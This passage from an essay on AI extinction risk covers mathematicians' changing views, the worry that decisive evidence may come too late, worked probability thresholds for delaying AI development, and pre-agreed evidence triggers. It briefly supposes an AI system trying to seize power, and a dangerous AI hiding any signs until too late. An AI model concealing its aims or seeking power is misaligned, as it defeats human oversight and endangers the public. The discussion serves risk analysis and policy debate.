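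Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, has changed his mind the most about extinction, though he remains very uncertain. In January 2025 he mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear it would have any. He now counts his old objections among those that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He agreed to advise Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he should be, and that prompted him to read more. He says he was affected by arguments, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, and disturbing details of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The theorems matter less in his account, which makes sense because they are evidence about what AI can do, while his doubts were about what it would want.

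The three agree more about policy than about the level of risk. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety than mathematicians can. Klainerman rejects the talk of extinction but thinks companies should build powerful tools for science and medicine instead of machines meant to surpass people at everything.

### Whether decisive evidence could come too late

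If views converge only after very strong evidence appears, waiting for agreement may be dangerous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. They reply that governments still have to set priorities and, for example, do not worry much about an alien invasion.

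Rapid progress makes the problem worse. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a law or treaty might take. A 27-hour horizon would become about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. There might also be no further warning after the strongest evidence of danger, such as an AI system trying to seize power and failing.

However, the argument gives nobody a reason to raise their estimate. If a dangerous AI would show no signs until it was too late, then seeing no signs is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so the sceptic stays at 1%. The argument does affect the value of waiting, which depends on how often a warning would come in time.

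In the earlier example, the minister had to decide now, and a year's delay was worthwhile if the risk was above 2%. Suppose instead that a coming catastrophe has a 50% chance of giving a clear warning early enough for a delay to work just as well. The minister can then save money by waiting to decide, and should delay now only if the risk is above about 4%. If the chance of such a warning is 90%, the threshold rises to about 17%. In all three cases, the colleague at 30% would act immediately, while the sceptic at 1% would wait. For people in between, the chance of a timely warning can matter more than their exact p(doom).

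This also answers the comparison with aliens. When the estimated risk is tiny, a delay isn't worthwhile even if no warning would ever come. The possibility that evidence will come late justifies early action only for people who already have some reason to take the danger seriously, and this year's incidents give more reason to worry about AI than anyone has to worry about an alien invasion.

People can also agree to act without agreeing about the risk. A likelihood ratio just over 2 is enough to take the sceptic past the minister's original threshold of 2%. With a ratio of 10, he would put the risk at 9% and his colleague would put it at 81%, but both would support the delay. They would still disagree about a long halt that, like the year's delay, halved the risk but cost twenty times as much, because it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 40%.

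People who disagree about the risk could agree on what evidence would trigger which action before anyone knows whom the result will favour. Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger of this kind, which applies when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that line already, while the company has said that it may do so soon. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right without seeing the redacted evidence.
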